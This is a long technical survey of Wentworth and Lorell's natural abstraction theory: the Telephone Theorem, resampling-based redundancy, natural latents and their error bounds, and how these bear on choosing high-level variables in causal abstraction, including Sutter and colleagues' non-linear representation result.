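Suppose a message consists of two independent fair bits. Each player copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

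| Steps | Chance the noisy bit is wrong | Information in the noisy bit | Information in both bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits | 1.53 bits |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.008 bits | 1.008 bits |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0 | 1 bit |

The conserved quantity here is the value of the perfectly copied bit. At any finite step, fₙ also includes weak evidence about the other bit. Someone who receives a 1 for that bit can be 55.4% confident after ten steps that the original was 1, and 54.3% confident after eleven. Because this confidence changes at every step, the constraint holds only in the limit.

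Collisions in the box of gas preserve the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth points out that these are equivalent to the usual variables of temperature, density and pressure, so the theorem offers an explanation of why physicists use those variables to describe a gas at equilibrium.

Information can also survive without exact copying. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a third, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each, and then discarding the original. He cuts two new pieces to match each of these, and so on, doubling the number every time. After 100 generations, a single string typically differs from the original by about 10σ. Independent errors largely cancel in the average of all the strings, so its error after n generations has standard deviation σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. The average changes less and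 less between generations, so it is a conserved quantity in the limit. Wentworth suspects that every constraint of this approximate kind involves an average over many independent errors, but he has no proof.

In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Lang finds the mathematics close to a tautology. He reduces it to two statements: to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep the probabilities that Mₙ implies for M₀, and these probabilities eventually stop changing. The first is true by definition. Lang thinks Wentworth wants a stronger result, in which something tangible, such as the temperature of a gas, replaces the probabilities, but he sees no general method for finding such quantities. He also notes that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed and varies how far away the evidence about it is. The theorem doesn't provide a summary of a nearby object that works for predictions about many different distant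 places.

The theorem also leaves out interventions. A chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ describes exactly the same distributions as its reverse, M₂ → M₁ → M₀, and the proof works for any Bayes net, whether or not its arrows represent causes. The graph still determines which variables are far apart, but the result doesn't involve the requirement that two interventions with the same summary have the same effect.

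### Redundancy by resampling

The conserved quantities depend on the choice of blankets. Layers of air around a toaster define one notion of distance and snapshots in time define another, and each may have its own summary. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth tried to find a single summary for the whole system. He observed that information surviving many layers must be present in every layer, and is therefore redundant. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal.

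Wentworth defines redundancy through resampling. The process starts with variables X₁, …, Xₙ, their joint distribution and a value for each variable. Each step picks one variable and replaces its value with a new draw from its distribution given the current values of all the others. If X⁰ denotes the initial values and X^∞ the values after arbitrarily many steps, the redundant information is the information about X⁰ that remains in X^∞. Its amount is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞).

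Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people. At a position where all the other genomes agree, the redrawn genome will almost certainly agree too. If 10% of the others carry a mutation, the redrawn genome has about a 10% chance of carrying it. Redrawing therefore preserves what the genomes have in common but loses what is particular to each person.

A smaller example is a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always correct, resampling either one given the other restores its original value, so the one bit of information is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each resampling has a 10% chance of changing the value, like the noisy bit in the game of telephone. The value drawn at the tenth resampling carries only about 0.008 bits of information about the original record.

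A simple argument connects resampling to the Telephone Theorem. Suppose two blankets that don't overlap both determine the same conserved quantity. Resampling a variable can disturb at most one of them. The other still determines the quantity, so the new value must be consistent with it, and the quantity survives resampling. Since this holds for any choice of blankets, the information that survives resampling should include every summary the Telephone Theorem could produce. Wentworth concluded that parts of the system that are far apart, under any notion of distance, should be independent given this information. In the gear, the rattling of distant pieces of metal should be independent given the overall rotation.

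Resampling requires only a joint distribution, so it applies to a collection of genomes or pencils, where no graph of physical neighbours is available. For the same reason, the definition cannot distinguish the two flips of a hidden coin from the noisy copying device, whereas Wentworth's 2020 criterion would have treated them differently.

Under this definition, if a system has finitely many variables and every combination of values is possible, enough resampling erases all the information. Wentworth therefore considers infinitely many variables, but the result then depends on how one takes the limits. Suppose n people measure the same stick, each with an error of about σ. In each round, we resample the length of the stick given all the measurements, and then resample the measurements given the length. The average measurement drifts by roughly σ/√n per round, or σ√(T/n) over T rounds. With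 10,000 measurements and an error of 1 millimetre, this is about 0.1 millimetres after 100 rounds and 10 millimetres after a million. Information about the original length survives if n grows much faster than T and disappears if T grows much faster than n. Wentworth acknowledged the problem but left it for a mathematician, since he was aiming for what he called "physics-level rigor".

Another problem is that resampling one variable at a time preserves information present in only two variables. A system of unrelated pairs of identical variables would count as entirely redundant, although no information in it extends beyond a pair. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest resampling several variables at once, but then we have to decide how many.

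### Finite distances, dimension and missing proofs

Chan and colleagues also question whether the infinite limit is the right place to look for abstractions. A gear's rotation speed is a useful abstraction that matters to somebody a few feet away, but it makes no detectable difference in another galaxy or at the end of the universe. They think that most interesting abstractions are like this.

The limit can be misleading, as the game of telephone shows. Suppose the players copy the reliable bit almost perfectly, with one flip in a million steps on average. The two bits together carry about 1.008 bits of information after ten steps and 0.989 after a thousand. The reliable bit is clearly the right summary over this whole range. Yet all the information disappears in the limit, so the theorem identifies no conserved quantity. Chan and colleagues suggest that a better theory might involve finding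 such plateaus, where information stays nearly constant over a long stretch. It would also have to determine whether a system has clearly separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition between them.

Another gap is that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts low-dimensional summaries, but the Telephone Theorem doesn't imply them. If the players copy a million-bit message perfectly, the theorem still applies, and the conserved quantity is the entire message. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth nevertheless called the claim "basically proven", provided his proofs held up, though he said he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension. Chan and colleagues reject this description because low dimension is what the claim is about. They agree that the world contains many good low-dimensional summaries, but they think the evidence for this comes from examples and intuition.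 Wentworth's slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly present low-dimensional summaries as an empirical finding.

The results about resampling also lack full proofs. Wentworth's argument that distant parts are independent given the redundant information relies on an earlier theorem in the same post. According to that theorem, a system whose variables interact only with their neighbours keeps this local structure once the redundant information is known. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that his proof of the theorem is incorrect and that the theorem may be false. They sketch their own argument for why the redundant information should include the Telephone Theorem's summaries, but say they cannot be sure a proof exists.

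Wentworth also hoped to use the faulty theorem to show that, given the redundant information, most of a system follows an exponential-family distribution, the form that makes the repaired sensor model compact. He had a theorem that yields this form for sparsely connected systems, but it requires a low-dimensional summary, and applying it here also requires the local structure to remain intact. Neither condition has been proved in this setting. Wentworth put the chance that the result is false at 80%.

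Chan and colleagues add that mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to use. If a player encrypts a message with a scheme that nobody can break in practice, the encrypted version still carries all the information about the original. The message would count as conserved under the theorem, although no distant observer could read it.

In his reply, Wentworth accepted most of these points. He agreed that a theory has to cover finite distances and the way systems represent information, and said he was already working on both. He called his claim about low dimension overexcited. He had assumed from physics that deterministic constraints would be few and simple in practice, but he now thought this was arguably untrue in general. He defended his informal style, arguing that precise proofs are of little use until one has the right definitions, though he later admitted that the finite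 case was harder than he expected. He did not accept their objection that redundancy depends on which variables one chooses, because he believes the local structure of physics settles the choice well enough.

Two months after the critique, Wentworth (2023) proposed a replacement for the Telephone Theorem in *The Lightcone Theorem*, a post he developed with David Lorell's help. He described the Telephone Theorem as his main foundation for the past year and a half. He and Lorell later settled on the conditions for a natural latent, which apply to a finite number of variables and allow for approximation errors.

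## Natural latents: mediation and redundancy

The conditions for a natural latent are easiest to state for a system with two parts. Write X₁ and X₂ for the parts, for instance two chunks of gas, and Λ for a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell impose two conditions:

- Mediation: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ), so the parts are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, so either part alone reveals Λ.

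With more than two parts, all of them must be independent given Λ, and each must reveal Λ by itself.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. A constant is redundant, since its value is known without looking at either part. But X₁ usually isn't redundant, because it contains information that X₂ lacks, and a constant usually doesn't mediate, because it contains none of the information the parts share. A natural latent has to contain everything the parts share and nothing that belongs to only one of them.

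Exact natural latents exist only for special distributions. Suppose two colleagues always live in the same city but choose their addresses within it independently. The city is an exact natural latent because it can be determined from either address, and the addresses are independent given the city. In a table with one colleague's addresses as rows and the other's as columns, the possible pairs form a separate block for each city, and every other entry is zero. In an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell point out that without such zeros, when every combination of values is possible, an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent.

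### Errors in bits

Few real systems have such clean zeros, so the useful version of the theory allows for errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits it costs to describe data using the wrong distribution. Here the wrong distribution is the one that satisfies the condition exactly. The errors then reduce to familiar quantities:

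ε_med = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), ε₁ = H(Λ | X₁), ε₂ = H(Λ | X₂).

The mediation error ε_med is the information the parts still share once Λ is known. The redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainty about Λ that remains after looking at one part. Λ is an approximate natural latent if all three are small.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the post that introduced this form of redundancy, leaves open whether low entropy of the latent given the part means that some function of the part equals the latent with high probability. It does if the latent has finitely many values, because a standard inequality then bounds the probability that the best guess of Λ from X₁ is wrong by ε₁/2. The converse fails because even if errors are rare, the entropy can be high when the latent could take very many values in those cases.

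### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same parts, X₁ and X₂. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ can be determined from either part alone, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. So any information that both parts contain must also be in any latent that accounts for their dependence.

The exact proof is short when the variables have finitely many values. Redundancy gives Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value Λ can take, the parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since they are also equal, each is independent of itself. It must then be constant, because if it takes a value with probability p, then p = p², so p is 0 or 1. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

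For the approximate version, Wentworth and Lorell combine Bayes nets and add up the nets' errors. Ordinary entropy calculations give the same result. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors of Λ′.

1. Learning X₁ splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into two pieces: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁). The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁) = ε₁, because extra knowledge never increases entropy on average.
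2. Adding X₂ to Λ′ can only increase what the pair reveals about X₁, so I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).
3. On the right-hand side, the first term is ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′ | X₂) = ε₂, because nothing can reveal more about Λ′ than there is left to learn.

Together these steps give

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

The bound in the 2025 paper is ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red limits both redundancy errors. It agrees with the bound ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ when ε₁ and ε₂ are equal, and is looser when they differ.

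The paper's worked example shows the difference. Carol has a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, records the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, so ε₁ = 0, while the second leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. Given the bias, the paper's bound therefore limits uncertainty about the median to about 0.12 bits. Using the sum of the two errors lowers that limit to about 0.058 bits, the improvement that Wentworth and Lorell set as an exercise for the reader. A normal approximation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits.

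Carol's median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it leaves out most of the information the two batches share. By the same approximation, the batches share about 3.9 bits, and they still share about 2.9 bits once the median is known.

### Smallest, largest and translatable

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. Every other mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because as a mediator it determines all the others. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and contain the same information.

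In the gas, the full state of all the molecules between two distant chunks mediates between them, and it determines the temperature. Either chunk reveals whether the temperature is above 50°C, which the temperature also determines. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties could explain why different systems would come to represent the same things. A system that has to predict X₂ from X₁ through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and one that must not rely on any single input has reason to track redundant information. They expect this convergence but do not prove it, and their argument explains little about how a system would find a natural latent.

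The proven result concerns translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions using latents Λᴬ and Λᴮ. If Alice's latent is natural, it is the smallest mediator, so it must be a function of Bob's latent, whatever mediator Bob uses. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Λᴬ must therefore be a function of each of X₁ and X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

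The same argument applies to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its successor introduces new variables that fully explain how those parts are related. Any natural latent of the old theory is then a function of the new variables. A scientist can check whether a latent of the old theory is natural before the new theory exists. However, Bob's latent, or the new theory, must explain the whole dependence between the two parts, and any dependence it leaves unexplained enters the bound as ε_med.

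The approximate theorem requires both latents to belong to one joint distribution, but Alice and Bob have separate models. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines a latent as any conditional distribution P(Λ | X) added to the distribution of the observables X. Since Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X, one can use this definition to add both latents to it, for example by drawing each independently given X.

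Relaxing the agreement about X is much harder. Let X₁ be a string of a million random bits. Alice believes that X₂ is a copy of X₁, except that with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ it is an unrelated random string. Bob believes that X₂ is unrelated to X₁, except for a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that it is a copy. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet the whole string is a natural latent for Alice, with total error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is an equally good one for Bob, so their latents differ by a million bits. The difference between two agents' natural latents is therefore not bounded by any fixed multiple of the difference between their predictions.

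### Sensors reading a hidden bit

A small example shows how much the size of the parts matters. Suppose several sensors report a hidden fair bit B, each with an independent error probability of 0.1. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B, and two readings have 0.32 bits of mutual information.

Now let each part be a group of nine sensors. The majority vote of a group is wrong with probability about 0.0009, so the vote alone leaves 0.010 bits of uncertainty about B. The nine readings leave only about 0.005 bits, because they also show how close the vote was.

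| Parts | Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single sensors | the bit B | 0 | 0.47 and 0.47 |
| | the first reading | 0 | 0 and 0.68 |
| | a constant | 0.32 | 0 and 0 |
| Two groups of nine | the bit B | 0 | 0.005 and 0.005 |
| | the first group's majority | 0.006 | 0 and 0.015 |
| | a constant | 0.99 | 0 and 0 |

For the groups, both B and the majority vote are good approximate natural latents, and each nearly determines the other, as the theorem requires. B is an exact mediator, so the uncertainty about the vote given B is at most 0 + 0 + 0.015 bits, and the actual uncertainty is 0.010 bits.

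No other summary of two single readings would do much better than those in the table. The four possible pairs of readings form a square in which neighbouring corners share one reading. A summary that isn't constant must change along at least two sides of the square. On each side where it changes, seeing the shared reading leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the summary, and that reading occurs half the time. The two redundancy errors therefore add up to at least 0.68 bits. Only a constant summary avoids them, and it explains nothing. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about two flips of a coin with an unknown bias.

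This is also why they recommend dividing a system into a few large parts. For a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times, their early definition required only that any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. But the error bound for that definition grows with the number of parts, so they prefer two parts, the first 500 rolls and the last 500.

### Latents with noise in them

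The redundancy condition used so far is the deterministic one, in which each part nearly determines the latent. The original definition was weaker. A stochastic natural latent satisfies mediation, but its redundancy errors are

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂).

The stochastic redundancy errors are small when each part alone provides nearly all the information about Λ that both parts provide together, even if much uncertainty about Λ remains. The deterministic condition implies the stochastic one, since X₂ can't reveal more about Λ than X₁ leaves unknown.

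A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an example in which room temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, neither observation is evidence about the other. If you know whether the mirror is foggy, your skin provides no further information about the temperature. Temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because you can't tell the exact temperature from a foggy mirror. You can tell from either observation which side of a threshold the temperature is on. Another reader noticed that the example works only if both signals change at about the same temperature.

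The weaker condition complicates the theory because two stochastic natural latents need not determine each other. They only have to contain the same information about the observables. For example, adding an unrelated coin flip to one stochastic natural latent gives another. Wentworth and Lorell therefore asked in a March 2025 draft when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. In the September version, they ask when one agent's latents are a function of the other's.

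The central theorem also needs an extra assumption in the stochastic case. Let X₁, X₂ and Λ be three independent coin flips, and let Λ′ record whether X₁ and Λ differ. Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ because they are already independent. Neither part reveals anything about Λ′, so Λ′ meets the stochastic redundancy condition. But someone who knows Λ and then learns Λ′ can work out X₁, so Λ does not contain everything Λ′ reveals about the parts. To exclude such cases, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Λ and Λ′ are independent given X₁ and X₂. They can usually satisfy this assumption by drawing a new copy of the natural latent from its distribution given X₁ and X₂.

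The noise in that copy matters. Suppose Carol uses the exact total number of heads in both batches instead of the coin's bias. The total fails to mediate, because she can subtract the number of heads in the first batch from it to get the number in the second. It also fails the redundancy condition, because neither batch alone determines it. The last digits of the total contain information about how the batches relate, and the uncertainty in a random draw of the bias removes that information.

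Even the bias is a less perfect natural latent than it seems. Wentworth and Lorell expect two halves of a long run of rolls to give approximately the same estimate of a die's bias, and they do, but the error in bits doesn't vanish as the run gets longer. For Carol's coin, the first 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and all 2,000 provide about 4.9. The second batch adds half a bit, and it would still add half a bit if each batch had a million flips, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by a factor of about √2. The error does shrink relative to the information the batches share, since longer batches share more. Temperature behaves in the same way if equal chunks of gas give independent estimates of it. For continuous quantities like these, "approximately natural" makes sense only relative to how much information the parts share.

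### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, because any three variables provide one if each mediates between the other two, but deterministic natural latents have cleaner theorems. When the conditions hold exactly, the existence of a stochastic natural latent guarantees the existence of a deterministic one, because the table of probabilities splits into blocks and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof of the approximate case, and in August they announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had found one.

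Their argument first replaces Λ with a new draw from its distribution given X₂ alone. The new latent depends on X₁ only through X₂, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The proof then improves this latent until no error can fall without another rising, and merges any values that imply the same distribution for one of the parts. For the first step, they relied on a lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which states that the new latent's other redundancy error is at most nine times the original limit.

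In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the lemma was wrong. Its proof scales all the errors down towards zero by making the latent blank most of the time, and then uses an approximation to the KL divergence that is accurate only when the differences between probabilities are small relative to the probabilities themselves. The scaling shrinks both at the same rate, so the approximation does not become more accurate. Gillen and Harwood also had a numerical counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and they soon found cases in which the factor has no upper limit, so the lemma fails whatever constant it uses. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance of a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory at over 80%.

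That seems too pessimistic in hindsight. The central theorem and the translation result never use the lemma, since they assume deterministic redundancy from the start. Gillen also spent much of a week searching for a counterexample to the conjecture without finding one, and the deterministic errors he found were always within a factor of two of the stochastic ones. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, added that if the latent is any function of X₁ and X₂, its redundancy errors are at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). This bound is useful only when the parts nearly determine each other.

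At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so it penalises differences in both directions. Under this measure, the new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and its other two errors are at most five times the sum of the original three. Lorell was not sure this was the right measure of error, and the lemma covers only the first step of the lost proof.

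According to a note now on the original post, its authors could not repair the invalid step, and a new proof followed a year later, in August 2026. Lorell produced the new proof with the help of language models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of them has deterministic errors that sum to at most C times the sum of any latent's stochastic errors. C was 1,771 at first, and later work has reduced it to 96. Numerical experiments suggest that the best possible value is about 2. The proof has no readable version yet, but someone who had independently stated the conjecture in Lean confirmed that it also proves their statement.

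The result settles the question of principle, but the constant is still too large for most uses. In the example with two groups of nine sensors, the stochastic errors of B add up to about 0.009 bits. Multiplying by 96 gives a bound of almost 0.9 bits, when the groups share only 0.99 bits. Computing the majority vote's total error directly gives about 0.02 bits, far below the theorem's bound.

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. This matters because sometimes every function that mediates at least as well as the stochastic latent has much larger redundancy errors. For example, suppose there are two single sensors, and the latent equals the first reading 1% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy errors add up to only 0.007 bits, and it mediates slightly better than a constant does. Any function of the readings that mediates at least as well must vary. Its redundancy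 errors are then at least 0.68 bits, about a hundred times as much, because it can't be informative only on rare occasions as the random latent is.

### One distribution and no interventions

All these conditions and errors are defined on a single joint distribution, without interventions, so they cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from a copying device, even when a good natural latent exists. Suppose a machine takes the readings of the first nine sensors, computes the probability that the hidden bit is 1, draws a new bit with that probability, and generates nine readings from it to replace the second group's. The two groups have the same joint distribution as before, so the first group's majority vote is just as good a natural latent. But if someone alters the first group's readings before the machine takes them, the distribution of the second group's readings changes, which would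 not happen with two groups of real sensors.

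## Using redundancy to select high-level variables

Causal consistency usually allows more than one map τ. A map that keeps every low-level detail is always consistent. So is one that gives each high-level variable a single possible value, because a model in which nothing can vary makes no wrong predictions. Many other maps lie between these extremes, and redundancy might give a reason to prefer one of them.

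### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The choice is widest when the modeller may translate the low-level variables before clustering them. Researchers who study neural networks usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations of a layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this limit, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any neural network that solves the task.

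The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Different inputs must lead to different states in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The theorem covers the interventions researchers use in practice, which copy values from runs on other inputs, but not every possible setting of the neurons.

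The proof in effect builds a look-up table into the translation. Because the inputs are countable, the proof can assign a different real number to every state that occurs, and it writes such a code into each translated variable. The translated variables assigned to a variable of the algorithm are then enough to compute it. Replacing some translated variables with their values from another run usually creates a combination that no input produces. The proof maps each such combination back to a state that the network never otherwise reaches, and from which the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer.

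Sutter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds such translations. They ran a network on two inputs and translated the hidden states. In the first run, they replaced the translated variables that stand for one of the algorithm's variables with their values from the second run, then translated back and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap. Training adjusted the translation, but not the network, to raise this accuracy.

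One experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm's single inner variable records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a non-linear translation, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the algorithm must have come from the translation. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex translation was nearly perfect at every stage of training.

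Another experiment used small networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task is to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c each indicate whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm first computes the two variables "a and b" and "b and c", and a second first computes the two variables "b" and "a or c". Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With linear translations, accuracy in that layer was nearly perfect for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. With non-linear translations, the difference almost disappeared.

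The theorem doesn't cover the untrained language models, because they don't solve the task, so the evidence about them comes only from the experiments. When the researchers trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the untrained model but stayed perfect on the trained one. Testing on new material can therefore expose a translation that memorises. It may not show which algorithm a trained network uses, since the rival algorithm in the logical task did well on newly sampled vectors.

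Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an additional assumption about how networks encode information, such as linearity. They lean towards linearity because the accuracy of linear translations in the sentence task rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, but they say they cannot justify this preference formally.

Redundancy could be another such assumption, provided the modeller fixes the parts, such as groups of neurons, before translating anything. In the proof's translation, each translated variable alone determines the layer's whole state. The whole state is then an exact natural latent over the translated variables, so the natural latent conditions don't narrow the choice of high-level variables.

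### A chain of three clusters

Even with fixed clusters and no translation, many maps are consistent. In one example system, three clusters form a chain, and each contains a signal bit Sᵢ and a private noise bit Nᵢ. The first signal is a fair coin flip, and each later cluster copies its signal from the cluster before, so S₂ = S₁ and S₃ = S₂. The noise bits are independent fair coin flips that affect nothing else. Experimenters may set the bits of any cluster.

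A constructive abstraction computes one high-level variable, Yᵢ, from each cluster. Four natural choices all satisfy the abstract invariance condition:

- **Both bits.** Nothing is lost, so the condition holds trivially.
- **Neither bit.** Each Yᵢ has only one possible value, so no two interventions can have different high-level effects.
- **Only the noise.** The high-level model consists of three unrelated coin flips. Setting a cluster never changes the noise in another cluster, and the model predicts this correctly.
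- **Only the signal.** The high-level model is the chain Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃. Changing a noise bit while keeping the signal has no effect on later clusters.

These four are among 3,375 possible constructive maps, since the four values of each of the three clusters can be grouped in 15 ways (15³ = 3,375). The invariance condition requires only that if Y₂ or Y₃ depends on its cluster's signal at all, the high-level variable before it determines that signal. Of the 3,375 maps, 372 satisfy this condition.

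Exact transformation, the original definition from Rubenstein and colleagues, allows even more maps. Suppose each Yᵢ records only whether the signal and noise bits in its cluster differ. This map breaks the rule but still qualifies as an exact transformation. Because the noise bits are fair, the Y values of the other clusters remain independent coin flips when one cluster is set, exactly as a high-level model of three unrelated variables predicts.

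We now apply the conditions for a natural latent, with the three clusters as the parts and the three high-level variables together as the candidate latent.

| What each cluster keeps | Information two clusters still share given the latent | Uncertainty about the latent given one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Neither bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Only the noise | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Only the signal | 0 | 0 |

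Only the signal satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Keeping both bits fails redundancy because one cluster gives no information about the noise in the other two, and keeping neither fails mediation because the clusters still share the signal.

Of the other 371 maps, only two satisfy the conditions. One keeps the signal in only the first cluster, the other keeps it in only the first two, and neither keeps anything from the remaining clusters. Both give the same latent, because one copy of the signal is enough. No other latent is possible. The signal mediates between the clusters, so by the central theorem on natural latents, any variable that can be recovered from each cluster must be a function of the signal. A function of one bit is either constant or equivalent to the bit, and a constant doesn't mediate. The conditions thus reduce 372 consistent maps to three, all with the same latent.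 If the latent must also be recoverable from each high-level variable alone, only the map that keeps the signal in every cluster remains.

### The combined criterion as a procedure

Put together, the two theories suggest the following procedure, which is a reconstruction and not a published algorithm.

1. Divide the low-level variables into clusters X₁, …, Xₙ and list the allowed interventions.
2. Search for a latent Λ whose mediation and redundancy errors over the clusters fall below chosen thresholds.
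3. For each cluster, find a function fᵢ that recovers Λ from Xᵢ, and let Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) be a high-level variable.
4. Test whether allowed interventions that set the high-level variables to the same values have the same high-level effects. If they do, build the high-level equations. If they don't, reject the candidate.

The deterministic version of redundancy is the useful one for the third step because the map τ must assign one high-level state to each low-level state, which a latent with its own noise cannot do.

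When the conditions hold exactly, the second step follows a fixed procedure. For two clusters, we draw a point for every value of each cluster and join two points if their values can occur together. Each connected group of points corresponds to one block of the probability table, like a city in the example of the two colleagues, so the group's label is the natural latent if an exact one exists. In the three-cluster example, two neighbouring clusters have eight points in total, which form one group for each value of the signal.

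This method fails once rare errors make every combination possible, because all the points then form a single group. The search has to be numerical instead, and trying every candidate is infeasible because even a cluster of four bits has 16 values, which can be grouped in more than ten billion ways.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that natural latents over the same parts determine each other up to the size of their errors, so two researchers who use the same clusters cannot find very different latents.

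Observational data are enough for the second and third steps but not for the fourth. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, a cancer drug comes in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and only they benefit from doing so. A simple high-level model with one variable for complete treatment and another for recovery can match the observational data perfectly, including the 85% recovery rate among patients who take both doses. But if doctors gave both doses to everyone, only 50% would recover. The procedure therefore needs either a low-level causal model or experiments, in addition to the clusters, the list of interventions, the thresholds and the joint distribution.

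### Several high-level variables

In the three-cluster example, all three high-level variables have the same value unless someone intervenes, which isn't true of most causal models. If each copy of the signal has a 10% chance of error, the chain S₁ → S₂ → S₃ is still a good causal model, but the three clusters no longer share a good natural latent. The best-placed candidate, S₂, mediates exactly, but knowing only one of the outer clusters leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant is perfectly redundant, but it leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information between neighbouring clusters.

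One remedy is to look for redundancy within each cluster. If every cluster has two halves, and each half contains a copy of the cluster's signal and its own noise bit, then the signal is an exact natural latent over the two halves. The modeller finds three latents, one per cluster, and can then study how each affects the next.

If single items provide too little information, the modeller can group them into larger parts. For instance, Wentworth and Lorell suggest using random samples of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts for the general statistical properties of dogs.

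Other systems have variables that are common to some parts but not to others. Suppose there are two weather stations in each of two valleys. Every station records a regional bit R, the bit for its own valley (A or B) and a private noise bit. All these bits are independent and fair. R is the only information that every station reveals, but it does not mediate between the stations, because those in the same valley also share their valley bit. The four stations therefore have no exact natural latent.

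A more flexible condition specifies which subsets of the parts must reveal the latent.

| Latent | Smallest sets of stations that reveal it | Information the latent leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| R | any single station | 1 bit within each valley |
| R and A | either station in the first valley | 1 bit within the second valley |
| R, A and B | any pair with one station from each valley | none |

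One informal proposal is to rank latents by how many subsets reveal them and how small those subsets are. This ranks R above the combination of all three bits, because each of four stations reveals R on its own, while revealing the combination takes a pair. But the combination explains all the dependence and R doesn't. The proposal therefore yields a set of latents that no other latent beats on every count, rather than a single best latent. All three latents in the table belong to that set.

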